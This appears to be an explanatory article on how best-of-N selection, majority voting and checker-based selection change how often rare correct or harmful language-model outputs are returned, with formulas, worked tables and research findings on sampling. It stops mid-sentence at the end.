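# How Best-of-N, Voting and Verifier Selection Change the Frequency of Rare AI Outputs

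## How a selection rule changes the frequency of a rare output

A large language model can give different answers to the same prompt. In a hundred runs, it may give one answer ninety times, another nine times and a third only once. Many AI systems draw several answers to a prompt and use a vote, a score or a test to choose which one to return. This choice can turn the once-in-a-hundred answer into the usual one or remove it almost entirely. That matters because the rare answer is sometimes the only correct or the only dangerous one.

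### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The model therefore gives every complete answer some probability, and each run draws one answer, called a sample, from that distribution. An unlikely token near the start can make the rest of the answer quite different.

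A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1 have about 99% and 1% at T = 0.5, and 75% and 25% at T = 2. When T is near zero, the software takes the most probable token almost every time. Users do not always control this setting. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it from their requests whenever the model reasons before answering.

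The base rate p of a class of outputs, such as correct answers or harmful ones, is the probability that a single sample belongs to that class. It depends on the model, the prompt and the settings.

### Four rules for using many samples

Let N be the number of samples that a system draws for one prompt. The most generous selection rule counts the prompt as solved if at least one of the N samples is correct. Researchers use this rule to measure what a model can do at all, but to give a user an answer, someone or something still has to recognize the correct sample. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study, drew several answers from the same model at a high temperature and combined them in different ways. It argues that a gain from such sampling shows that the model has at least one correct path to the answer, which stronger verification methods could bring out.

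A vote returns the final answer that occurs most often among the samples, even when no answer has more than half. Papers also call this majority voting or self-consistency. It works on answers that can match exactly, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Two essays almost never match, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) lists this as one of the method's limitations.

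For a prompt x and samples y₁ to y_N, Best-of-N returns the sample yᵢ with the highest score r(x, yᵢ). The score usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. The trained model gives any single answer a number meant to track its quality.

The remaining rule uses a checker, which accepts or rejects each sample separately. Checkers include programs that test whether code runs correctly and programs that verify mathematical proofs. The system draws up to N samples, stopping when the checker accepts one. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish verification, which judges each candidate against a standard of correctness, from ranking, which selects the best of several candidates. They warn that the literature uses these terms loosely and that some papers call a reward model a "verifier". A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Unit tests,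 which are short tests that programmers write for a piece of code, cover only some of the ways the code can fail, so they let some wrong programs through. Each wrong or unsafe sample that a checker accepts is a false acceptance.

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) compares three of the rules by plotting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on GPQA, a test of hard biology, chemistry and physics questions, under a majority vote, a learned scoring model and the any-success rule. The score reached 84.8% with the scoring model and a computing budget of 256 samples per question. It kept rising with more samples after the majority-vote score had stopped improving. This was research, and the model Anthropic released at the time did not offer parallel sampling.

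### Exposure and selection

Two different probabilities are easy to confuse at this point. Exposure is the probability that at least one of the N samples belongs to the class. It follows from the chance of missing. One sample falls outside the class with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all fall outside it with probability (1 − p)^N, so

exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For a class with a base rate of 1%, exposure is 9.6% with ten samples, 63.4% with a hundred and 95.1% with three hundred. For any base rate above zero, exposure approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

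Selection probability is the probability that the system's final output belongs to the class. Dividing it by the base rate gives the amplification, which is above 1 if the rule makes the class more frequent than the model does and below 1 if the rule makes it less frequent. Selection probability can be far smaller than exposure but never larger, because the rule can only choose among the samples drawn.

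The selection probability matters to a user who receives one answer selected from a hundred candidates. Exposure, the chance that the rare output appears at least once, matters to someone who reads all hundred. It also matters to a company that serves the same prompt to a hundred users without selection and is concerned about whether even one of them receives a harmful answer.

The exposure formula applies to one prompt at a time, not to an average over many prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an example from SRE-Bench, a set of tasks in which a model must work out the logic of compiled software without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them. The actual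 figure is probably lower because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and repetition adds little in either case.

Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. The safety equivalent, the any-of-N harm rate, is the share of prompts for which at least one of N samples is harmful. Both average over prompts the chance that such an output appears among the N samples, not the chance that it is selected.

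### What best-of-N does to a class

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps their order, such as doubling every score, leaves the winner unchanged. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces each score with its quantile u, the share of the model's outputs to the same prompt that score lower. A sample at quantile 0.99 scores higher than 99% of those outputs. Ignoring ties, a random sample's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

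Now suppose that a class fills the quantiles from a to b, so that every output in that range belongs to it and no output elsewhere does. Its base rate is the width of the range, p = b − a. The winner lies below b only if all N samples lie below b, which happens with probability b^N. By the same reasoning it lies below a with probability a^N. Best-of-N therefore returns the class with probability

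b^N − a^N.

Best-of-N can make a class of outputs at most N times as frequent as it is in single samples from the model. The probability density of the winner's quantile u is N·u^(N−1), the derivative of u^N. This density is highest at u = 1, where it equals N, so a range of width p can contain at most N × p of the probability. With eight samples, a class can therefore become at most eight times as frequent.

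Outputs in a real class seldom all score within one range. Let q(u) be the share of outputs at score quantile u that belong to the class. The selection probability is then the integral of q(u)·N·u^(N−1) from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues write this identity with true quality in place of q, and note that it was already standard. If the class is equally common at every score, q(u) equals p throughout and selection leaves the frequency unchanged. Because q(u) is never negative and averages p, selection can raise the frequency at most N-fold, even when the class's scores are scattered. The same limit applies to voting and any other rule that returns one of its own samples, because exposure is at most N × p.

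Best-of-N makes outputs more frequent above the score quantile where the density equals 1, and less frequent below it. That quantile is N^(−1/(N−1)), which is about 0.77 for ten samples and about 0.95 for a hundred. With a hundred samples, then, only outputs in roughly the top 5% of scores become more frequent. Gui and colleagues observe that at N = 64 about half of all selected outputs come from the top 1% (the exact figure is 47%). A scorer can have excellent average accuracy and still be poor at judging outputs in this upper tail.

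### A one-percent class and a hundred samples

Take a class with a base rate of 1% and a system that draws 100 samples. Exposure is 63.4% whatever the system does next. The selection probability depends on the rule and on how the rule treats the class:

| Rule and treatment of the class | Selection probability | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, class fills the top 1% of scores | 63.4% | 63 |
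| Best-of-N, class fills the 98th to 99th percentile | 23.3% | 23 |
| Best-of-N, class scores like everything else | 1% | 1 |
| Best-of-N, class fills the 90th to 91st percentile | 0.005% | 0.005 |
| Best-of-N, class fills the middle 1% of scores | about 2 in 10^30 | practically 0 |
| Best-of-N, class fills the bottom 1% of scores | 1 in 10^200 | practically 0 |
| Vote, a different answer has a base rate of 60% | below 1 in 10^26 | practically 0 |
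| Checker without errors | 63.4% | 63 |
| Checker that also accepts 1% of everything else | 43.5% | 44 |

When the class has the highest scores, best-of-N returns it every time it appears among the samples, so its selection probability equals its exposure, the maximum for any selection rule. With a base rate of 1% and 100 samples, amplification is 63 rather than the limit of 100, because 37% of sample sets contain no member of the class. Amplification is closer to the limit for rarer classes that also have the highest scores, and at a base rate of one in a million it is almost exactly 100.

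A class of outputs with mediocre scores is selected almost as rarely as one with the worst scores. A sample from the middle of the scale wins only if the other 99 score lower, and even a sample at the 90th percentile is unlikely to win. Selection therefore makes harmful outputs rarer as long as a few percent of the other outputs score higher, even if the scorer doesn't recognize harm as such. It also makes correct answers rarer if they score lower because they are awkwardly written.

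A class's selection probability can also rise and then fall as N grows. For outputs between the 98th and 99th percentiles, it is 8.7% with ten samples, about 25% with seventy and 23.3% with a hundred, but only 0.65% with five hundred, which is below their base rate. With five hundred samples, at least one almost always comes from the top percentile and scores higher. If the good answers lie in the lower band and the scorer overrates those in the top percentile, drawing more samples first improves the quality of the selected answer and then reduces it. Researchers call this fall in true quality overoptimization.

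An output can also be too rare to be likely to appear when N is small. Gui and colleagues show that a change confined to the top fraction δ of the scores can shift the average quality of the result by at most N × δ times the full range of quality. Suppose one output in ten thousand is harmful and outscores everything else. Best-of-N returns it for about one prompt in a thousand with ten samples, and for 63% of prompts with ten thousand samples.

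Under a vote, a rare answer wins only if it is sampled more often than every other answer. Suppose an answer has a base rate of 1%. If another answer has a base rate of 60%, the expected counts after a hundred samples are 1 and 60, and drawing more samples makes the rare answer even less likely to win. But if the other 99% of samples are spread over thousands of different wrong answers, the 1% answer can be the most common, in which case a large enough vote will return it.

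A checker's effect depends on its error rates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 samples belong to the class, and the checker accepts all of them but also mistakenly accepts 1% of the rest. It then accepts 99 samples from outside the class, so only about half of what it accepts is what the user wanted. Drawing more samples raises the chance that the checker accepts something, but doesn't change this ratio. Stroebl and colleagues base their case against unlimited resampling on this point. A checker that wrongly rejects half of the correct answers does less damage, because the system can draw more samples.

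The base rate alone does not determine how often a class of outputs is returned. A class with a 1% base rate can make up most of the returned answers or almost none. The calculation is also the same whether the class is good or bad. The 63.4% in the table could be the rate at which a system finds the only correct proof, or the rate at which it returns a dangerous instruction to which its scorer gives a high score.

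### Parallel sampling in current products

Several companies now sell systems that work on one request many times over. Of these, Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, describes its selection step most openly. Its *New Coding Model and Agent Interface* (2025) introduced running up to eight agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, in parallel on a single prompt. A later release added a judge that waits until all the agents have finished, evaluates each solution and picks a winner. A newer command, /best-of-n, runs one task on several different models at once, and another agent comments on the results so that the user can choose. Because these samples come from different models, each has its own base rate. Exposure, the chance that at least one sample contains the rare output, is then one minus the product of each model's chance of not producing it.

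Other makers disclose less. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) says that Deep Think uses parallel reasoning to explore several hypotheses at once. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode for its recent models, including GPT-6. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes this mode as applying more model work to a request before returning a single final answer, but doesn't explain how the system arrives at that answer. This matters because the limit of N applies when a system returns one of its samples unchanged. If the system merges several samples into a new text, that text may belong to a class that none of the samples belonged to.

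In the GPT-5.5 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model with parallel computation added. The company generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests the Pro version separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk. Using these proxies is reasonable if the combining step leaves harmful outputs about as frequent as before, which means an amplification near 1. A low base rate is not enough to establish this. It requires knowing how the combining step affects the harmful outputs that do occur, or directly testing what the full system returns.

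### Four views

Researchers have drawn four different lessons from this arithmetic. The most hopeful think a model's rare correct answers are still within reach, so developers should draw many samples and develop a good way to recognize success. Defenders of voting reply that correct answers tend to recur while mistakes vary, so a system should return the most common answer and accept the loss of rare ones. Critics of best-of-N argue that searching for the highest score also finds the scorer's mistakes, and that beyond some number of samples it finds more of those than of real quality. Some safety researchers argue that measuring the typical output is wrong when a single harmful one can do damage, and that developers should estimate the chance of at least one harmful output across all the samples they expect to draw.

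## The case for sampling widely to find rare correct answers

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly fail if it gets only one. With thousands of attempts and a reliable way to recognize success, it will usually solve the problem. Supporters of wide sampling conclude that a model can still find correct answers it rarely produces, though doing so takes a lot of computation.

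### What a rare answer costs

If correct answers have a base rate of 0.1%, the probability that N independent samples all miss is 0.999^N. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 samples, so 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. For any small base rate p, a 95% chance takes about 3/p samples, because e^(−3) is about 5%. An answer ten times as rare therefore needs ten times as many samples. The system can stop as soon as its checker accepts a sample, so with a limit of 3,000 it draws about 950 on average.

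Those samples help only if the system can tell which one is correct. If its checker makes no errors, the selection probability equals the exposure. Proof checkers come closest to this ideal. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics formally, a person states a theorem, a model writes a proof, and a program checks that every step follows. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a proof only if it compiles without errors, leaves no step unproved and contains the original statement word for word. The last condition stops a model from proving an easier theorem instead.

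Even then, the formal statement may not express what its author meant. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran an AI prover of the same name on a public collection of formal conjectures. The Poincaré conjecture has been proven, but the prover disproved the collection's version of it because the formal statement lacked a hypothesis. Lean correctly accepted the disproof, which was valid for the statement as written.

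### Repeated sampling in 2024

Much of the early evidence for this view comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). They tested models on five tasks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder word problems (MATH), mathematics problems in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and real software issues from GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on the first four tasks, mainly from two Llama 3 models, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite. Their main measure was pass@N.

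Drawing N samples once gives a noisy estimate of pass@N. Researchers usually draw a larger number M for each problem and count the C correct ones. They then calculate what share of all possible sets of N samples, taken from those M, would include at least one correct sample:

pass@N = 1 − (M − C choose N) / (M choose N),

averaged over the problems. If one sample in ten is correct, for example, half of all possible sets of five contain it, so the estimate for N = 5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the exposure formula would give 41%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the first method is right on average and the second is too low. The reason is that exposure rises more and more slowly as p grows, so overestimating p adds less to the result than underestimating it takes away.

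Small and weak models made some of the largest gains:

| Task and model | Pass@1 | Pass@N |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% at N = 250 |
| MATH, Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% at N = 10,000 |
| CodeContests, Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% at N = 10,000 |
| CodeContests, all Pythia models | 0% | 0% at N = 10,000 |

The 56% solved on GitHub issues exceeded the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system of the time. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, which shows that some correct answers are too rare to find in any number of attempts the researchers could try, if the model can produce them at all.

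The 57% on MATH calls for some caution because the researchers graded only the final answer, and with 10,000 attempts a model can reach a correct number through bad reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the solutions that reached the right answer and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. But those solutions came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the easier GSM8K problems, so this check doesn't explain how a model with 160 million parameters did so well on MATH.

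"Large Language Monkeys" also reports that common selection methods improved far less than pass@N as samples were added. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@N rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from voting, best-of-N with a reward model, or voting weighted by reward model scores rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. For most of the problems that the extra samples solved, the correct answer was among the samples but the system returned a different one. The case for wide sampling is therefore strongest where a checker exists.

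### Why the average improves so slowly

Brown and colleagues also found that, on many tasks, the negative logarithm of pass@N follows a power law in N. Once the model solves most problems, this quantity nearly equals the share of problems left unsolved, so that share falls roughly as N^(−α) for some constant α.

This was puzzling, because the failure rate on any single problem is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. A problem that the model solves in 1% of samples remains unsolved 37% of the time after 100 samples and about 0.004% of the time after 1,000. Under a power law with α = 0.5, the same tenfold increase in samples cuts the failure rate only about threefold.

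Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the mix of problems. Each problem has its own base rate. As N grows, the model finishes off the easier ones, and the average comes to depend on problems with very small base rates. If f(p) is the density of base rates across problems, the average failure rate is

failure(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp.

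Suppose that near zero the density has the form f(p) = c·p^(α−1). When N is large, only small values of p contribute much, and for these (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN). Substituting z = pN gives

failure(N) ≈ c·N^(−α) ∫₀^∞ z^(α−1) e^(−z) dz = c·Γ(α)·N^(−α).

The gamma function Γ(α) is the value of the integral and doesn't depend on N. A rougher argument gives the same result. After N samples, the unsolved problems are mostly those with base rates below about 1/N, and under this density their share of all problems is proportional to N^(−α).

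The exponent α determines how fast the returns diminish. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, which is twice as many if α = 1, four times if α = 0.5, and about ten times if α = 0.3. When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so very hard problems are plentiful.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the converse holds under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a density of this shape near zero. They then checked this on the Pythia models' MATH results, where the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and as a power law on average. They found the same pattern for harmful outputs. They also showed that fitting the distribution of base rates first estimates α more accurately than fitting a line to the pass@N curve, with about a tenfold reduction in relative error on synthetic data.

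The case for wide sampling is stronger if the failure rate follows a power law, because it then keeps falling toward zero as samples are added. This can happen only if no problem has a base rate of exactly zero. If 5% of problems do, the failure rate will level off at 5%. A base rate of zero is hard to distinguish from one near zero in a small test. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compares base rates of one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. Either will probably produce no correct answer in 256 samples. In 4,096 samples, the first has a 98% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and the second has a 4% chance.

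The power law also affects how to divide a sampling budget across many problems. A problem with base rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, and when α is 1 or less, the average of 1/p over problems is infinite. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, report that exponents below 1 are more common for language models. In that case, a system that stays on each problem until it succeeds will eventually use most of its budget on one very hard problem. The paper proposes sampling widely across problems instead, with one attempt at every unsolved problem before starting another round, and proves that no other schedule of independent attempts solves more problems on average when the difficulties are unknown in advance.

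### Machine-checked proofs

Formal mathematics is the best place to test this view, because Lean can identify one valid proof among thousands of failed attempts. Leang and colleagues' Pythagoras-Prover model writes each proof without access to its earlier failures, so its attempts are close to the independent samples in the formulas. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, the model solved 48 problems with 32 samples per problem, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048.

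The model could write valid proofs for these 45 additional problems, but too rarely for one to appear in 32 attempts. But each attempt uses about 18,700 tokens, so 2,048 attempts take roughly 38 million tokens for each problem that stays unsolved. The last doubling of the number of attempts solved only five more problems and left 579 unsolved.

A better model helps far more than a larger N. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench rankings from January 2026. InternLM 7B had solved four problems with 4,096 samples each, while Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86 with 184 attempts, during which it could correct its own errors.

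Since then, a single sample has come to include repeated revision. In h1, the model edits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again until Lean accepts the result or the money runs out. One attempt can last for days. Using GPT-5.5, Moalla and colleagues solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in one attempt each, and solved the last two with extra attempts. *Eureka* (2026) describes a similar system that used an inexpensive open-weight model and also proved 670, at an average cost of $0.17 per problem, including failures.

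Repeated runs still help these systems. *Eureka* reports that the first run proved 83.4% of the statements across all its benchmarks, and that restarting from saved work raised this to 94.2%. On olympiad problems, the number proved rose from 5 to 22 out of 24. Because these restarts build on earlier work, they aren't independent samples, and the exposure formula doesn't describe them.

Whether to extend one attempt or start another depends on the budget. Moalla and colleagues compared the two on five research problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Single long attempts reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, counting failures. Groups of three attempts cost $202 to reach the same rate, but repetition reached higher success rates at larger budgets. A single attempt can get stuck in a way that more time doesn't fix but a fresh start might.

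On open problems, correct outputs are still rare. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that an AI system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems with a budget of $300 each. The success rate was 3%, which works out to about $10,000 per solution. In additional attempts, two conjectures were each solved in only one of three tries, so a single attempt could easily have missed them. The 3% is an average over problems, so it can't be used in the exposure formula to forecast the results of repeated attempts.

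### Whether reinforcement learning removes rare answers

Sampling widely can find rare correct answers only if the model still gives them some probability, and training could remove it. Developers commonly improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates a group of samples for each problem, a checker marks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. This raises the base rate of correct answers on many problems but could lower it to almost nothing on others.

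Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning with the base models they started from in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 samples per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning.

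One plausible mechanism, described in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), is that correct samples for some problems are too rare to appear reliably in the groups used for training. If 1% of samples are correct and each group has eight, about 92% of groups contain no correct sample, so training has nothing to reinforce. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as shifting probability among solution strategies that many problems share. In that model, making one strategy more probable makes others less probable, including any that only the hardest problems need.

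Yang reexamined the evidence and found that the effect is real but smaller and less general than originally reported. In the original comparisons, estimates of pass@N at neighboring values of N reuse the same samples, so a visible crossing of two curves can be noise. Length limits also distort the comparisons, because base models tend to write longer solutions and unfinished solutions count as wrong. Among nine public models tested at the usual limits, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and only narrowly. It was no longer significant after correction for testing many models. With a much longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, starting between 11 and 63 samples. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss up to 128 samples.

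In the two smaller models, the whole loss came from about 3% of the problems, which the base model solved at least once in 128 samples and the trained model never solved. Other equally hard problems became much easier. The base model solved two problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 samples each. After training, one model solved the first in 105 of 128 samples and the second in none. On problems like the second, the trained models usually settled on one wrong answer and repeated it, so more samples would help little. Even when Yang gave a trained model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it finished correctly only 17% of the time.

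In a controlled experiment, Yang trained four versions of one small model by reinforcement learning and measured them on 3,000 problems with up to 4,096 samples. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and stayed behind, but at 4,096 samples they trailed by only 10 to 17 problems, which is within the statistical error. A version trained on worked solutions instead was still 24 problems ahead of the base model.

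Reinforcement learning can also expand the set of problems a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that a model trained to write formal specifications for programs beat its starting model at every N tested, reaching 96.3% against 85.7% at N = 256. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and failed on only one that the starting model did solve. The starting model might still overtake it at a larger N, but up to 256 samples this is a clear exception to the pattern. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that changing the order of training problems can also expand what a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* proposes keeping the model close to its original behavior on problems where correct samples are rare, and reports that this preserved those correct samples in a test on 3,000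 prompts.

The objection therefore limits the case for wide sampling but does not defeat it. In Yang's two clearest examples, training raised pass@1 by 8 and 11 percentage points and lowered pass@128 by about 2 points. A system with a sound checker can also split its samples between the trained model and the base model, because the checker will accept a correct proof from either.

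## The case for returning the most common answer

Most questions don't come with a proof checker. Defenders of voting argue that a system can often do without one, because correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. A word problem may have several correct solutions that all end at the same number, while the many possible mistakes lead to many different numbers. If twelve of forty samples answer 18 and no other number appears more than four times, the agreement is evidence for 18. Returning 18 discards the rare mistakes without relying on a learned scorer that a bad answer could fool.

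### From juries to language models

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each member votes independently and is right with probability p. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to decide correctly, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, each added pair of voters makes a correct decision less likely, so a single voter does best. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the theorem to more than two options. The correct option then doesn't need a probability above one half, as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single option.

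Repeated samples fit the independence assumption better than jurors do, because the software draws each sample separately from the same distribution, while jurors talk to each other and read the same newspapers. Voting also assumes that the correct answer is the most likely one, and that assumption can fail.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced voting over a model's reasoning, which they called self-consistency. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones. They had four models reason step by step, drew 40 samples per question and returned the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% with voting, up from 56.5% with a single answer built from the most probable token at each step. The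 best earlier result, 55%, had required fine-tuning GPT-3 and training a second model of the same size to judge its solutions.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sample by its probability under the model. With probabilities adjusted for length, this barely changed accuracy (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, right or wrong. Counting answers therefore provided information that the probabilities of individual solutions did not contain.

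Later comparisons between voting and learned scorers are mixed. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) drew eight samples per problem on four mathematics competitions. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, voting beat best-of-N on all four, even when best-of-N used a reward model with 72 billion parameters. On the 2025 AIME, voting scored 78.7%, and best-of-N with the better of two reward models scored 70.9%. But when the smaller Qwen3-1.7B answered without long reasoning, best-of-N with the larger reward model beat voting on all four. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 26.3% and voting scored 18.1%. Voting works only when the correct answer is already common among the samples, which is often not the case for a weak model.

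### How quickly a vote settles

Call the fraction of a model's samples that give a certain answer that answer's share. Suppose the leading answer has share p₁ and another has a smaller share p₂. The probability that the second answer ties or beats the first in a vote of N samples is at most

(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)^N.

The proof is short. Let D be the second answer's count minus the first's, and take any number t of at least 1. Whenever the second answer ties or wins, D is zero or more and t^D is at least 1. The probability of that outcome therefore can't exceed the average of t^D. Each sample multiplies t^D by t with probability p₂, by 1/t with probability p₁, and by 1 otherwise, so the average is

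(1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₂t + p₁/t)^N.

Choosing t = √(p₁/p₂) minimizes this and gives the limit above. With several rivals, the limit is the sum of one term for each. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) also proves that the rate is exact. For large N, each added sample shrinks the chance that the vote misses the leading answer by about this factor, which is set by the closest rival.

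Suppose the model gives only two answers, with shares of 60% and 40%. For odd N, the 40% answer wins if it gets more than half of the votes, and the binomial distribution gives the exact probability:

| N | Chance that the 40% answer wins | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 98% |
| 11 | 25% | 80% |
| 41 | 10% | 43% |
| 101 | 2% | 13% |
| 1,001 | about 8 in 100 billion | about 1 in a billion |

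The formula overstates the chance of error in small votes, but it shows that how quickly voting becomes reliable as samples are added depends more on the gap between the top two answers than on the leader's share alone. Voting is therefore more reliable when mistakes are scattered across many answers. If the leader still has 60% but the other 40% is divided equally among eight answers, each has only 5%. With 41 samples, the chance that any of the eight ties or beats the leader is then at most 3 in a million, compared with 10% when all the errors are the same answer.

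When one answer is much more common than the others, a few samples are enough to identify it, so a system can save samples by stopping once an answer is well ahead. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. Their rule stopped sampling when an answer led by three votes or after nine samples, whichever came first. It matched the accuracy of a 17-sample vote with 21% of the tokens.

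### A rare answer can still win

According to the abstract of *CGES*, a method for stopping votes early, voting fails "when the correct answer is infrequent". *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) predicts that voting lowers performance on problems the model gets right less than half the time. This holds when there are only two possible answers. With more, voting favors the correct answer if it is the most common one, however small its share. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model is right 30% of the time, and the correct answer still wins the vote because the wrong answers are diverse.

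The correct answer's share can be much smaller than 30%. Suppose it is 2%, and 98 wrong answers have 1% each. The model is wrong 98% of the time, yet a large enough vote almost always returns the correct answer. A hundred samples are too few, because the correct answer appears twice on average and at least one wrong answer usually appears four or more times by chance. Adding up the formula's limit over all 98 wrong answers shows that about 4,500 samples are enough to bring the chance of failure below 5%. A system with an errorless checker would need about 150 samples to have a 95% chance of returning the correct answer.

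Models sometimes scatter their answers this widely. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) drew up to 1,024 samples per problem from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a set of olympiad science problems and found about 250 distinct answers per problem. They studied how many samples it takes to certify, with a chosen risk of error, that a particular answer is the model's most common one. If that answer has share p and leads the next by δ, the number of samples has to grow at least in proportion to p/δ² + 1/p. Halving the lead quadruples the first term. The second term covers the possibility that a more common answer exists but hasn't appeared yet. Certification takes fewer samples when answers are concentrated. For Qwen3-30B on questions about emergency-room patients, it took about twelve on average.

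Ota and colleagues stress that such a certificate says nothing about correctness. It establishes only which answer the model gives most often.

### When a wrong answer leads

The formula applies whichever answer is correct. If the correct answer is the one with 40%, accuracy falls from 40% with one sample to 25% with eleven and 2% with 101, as the table above shows. With more votes, accuracy on such a question approaches zero as fast as it would approach 100% if the more common answer were correct. The vote count can't show which answer is correct. Goodin notes that when an election splits 60 to 40, the jury theorem implies that the average voter is right either 60% or 40% of the time, and someone still has to decide which.

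Across many questions, the accuracy of a very large vote approaches the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most common one, apart from ties. That explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's majority-vote score on GPQA stopped improving while its score under other rules still rose. More votes can lower accuracy, both on individual questions and on average, contrary to the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy under voting improves steadily with N. As described in Bahuguna's study below, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that average accuracy can rise and then fall as a vote grows. They traced this to a mix of easy questions, on which more votes raise accuracy, and hard ones, on which more votes lower it.

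Li and Long drew nine samples for each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. A wrong answer was more common than the correct one on 28.4% of the problems with GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On most of these problems the correct answer never appeared, so no selection rule could have returned it. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems. A perfect checker would have returned the correct answer on those problems from the same nine samples.

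Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the damage question by question on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA with 198 multiple-choice questions. Two small models answered each question 64 times. Bahuguna counted a question as made worse if a 64-sample vote had a lower expected accuracy than a single sample. The predictions came from 47 of the questions, and Bahuguna fixed them before analyzing the other 151. One was that voting would make at least a third of the questions worse for both models, and it held easily. Over all 198 questions, the results were:

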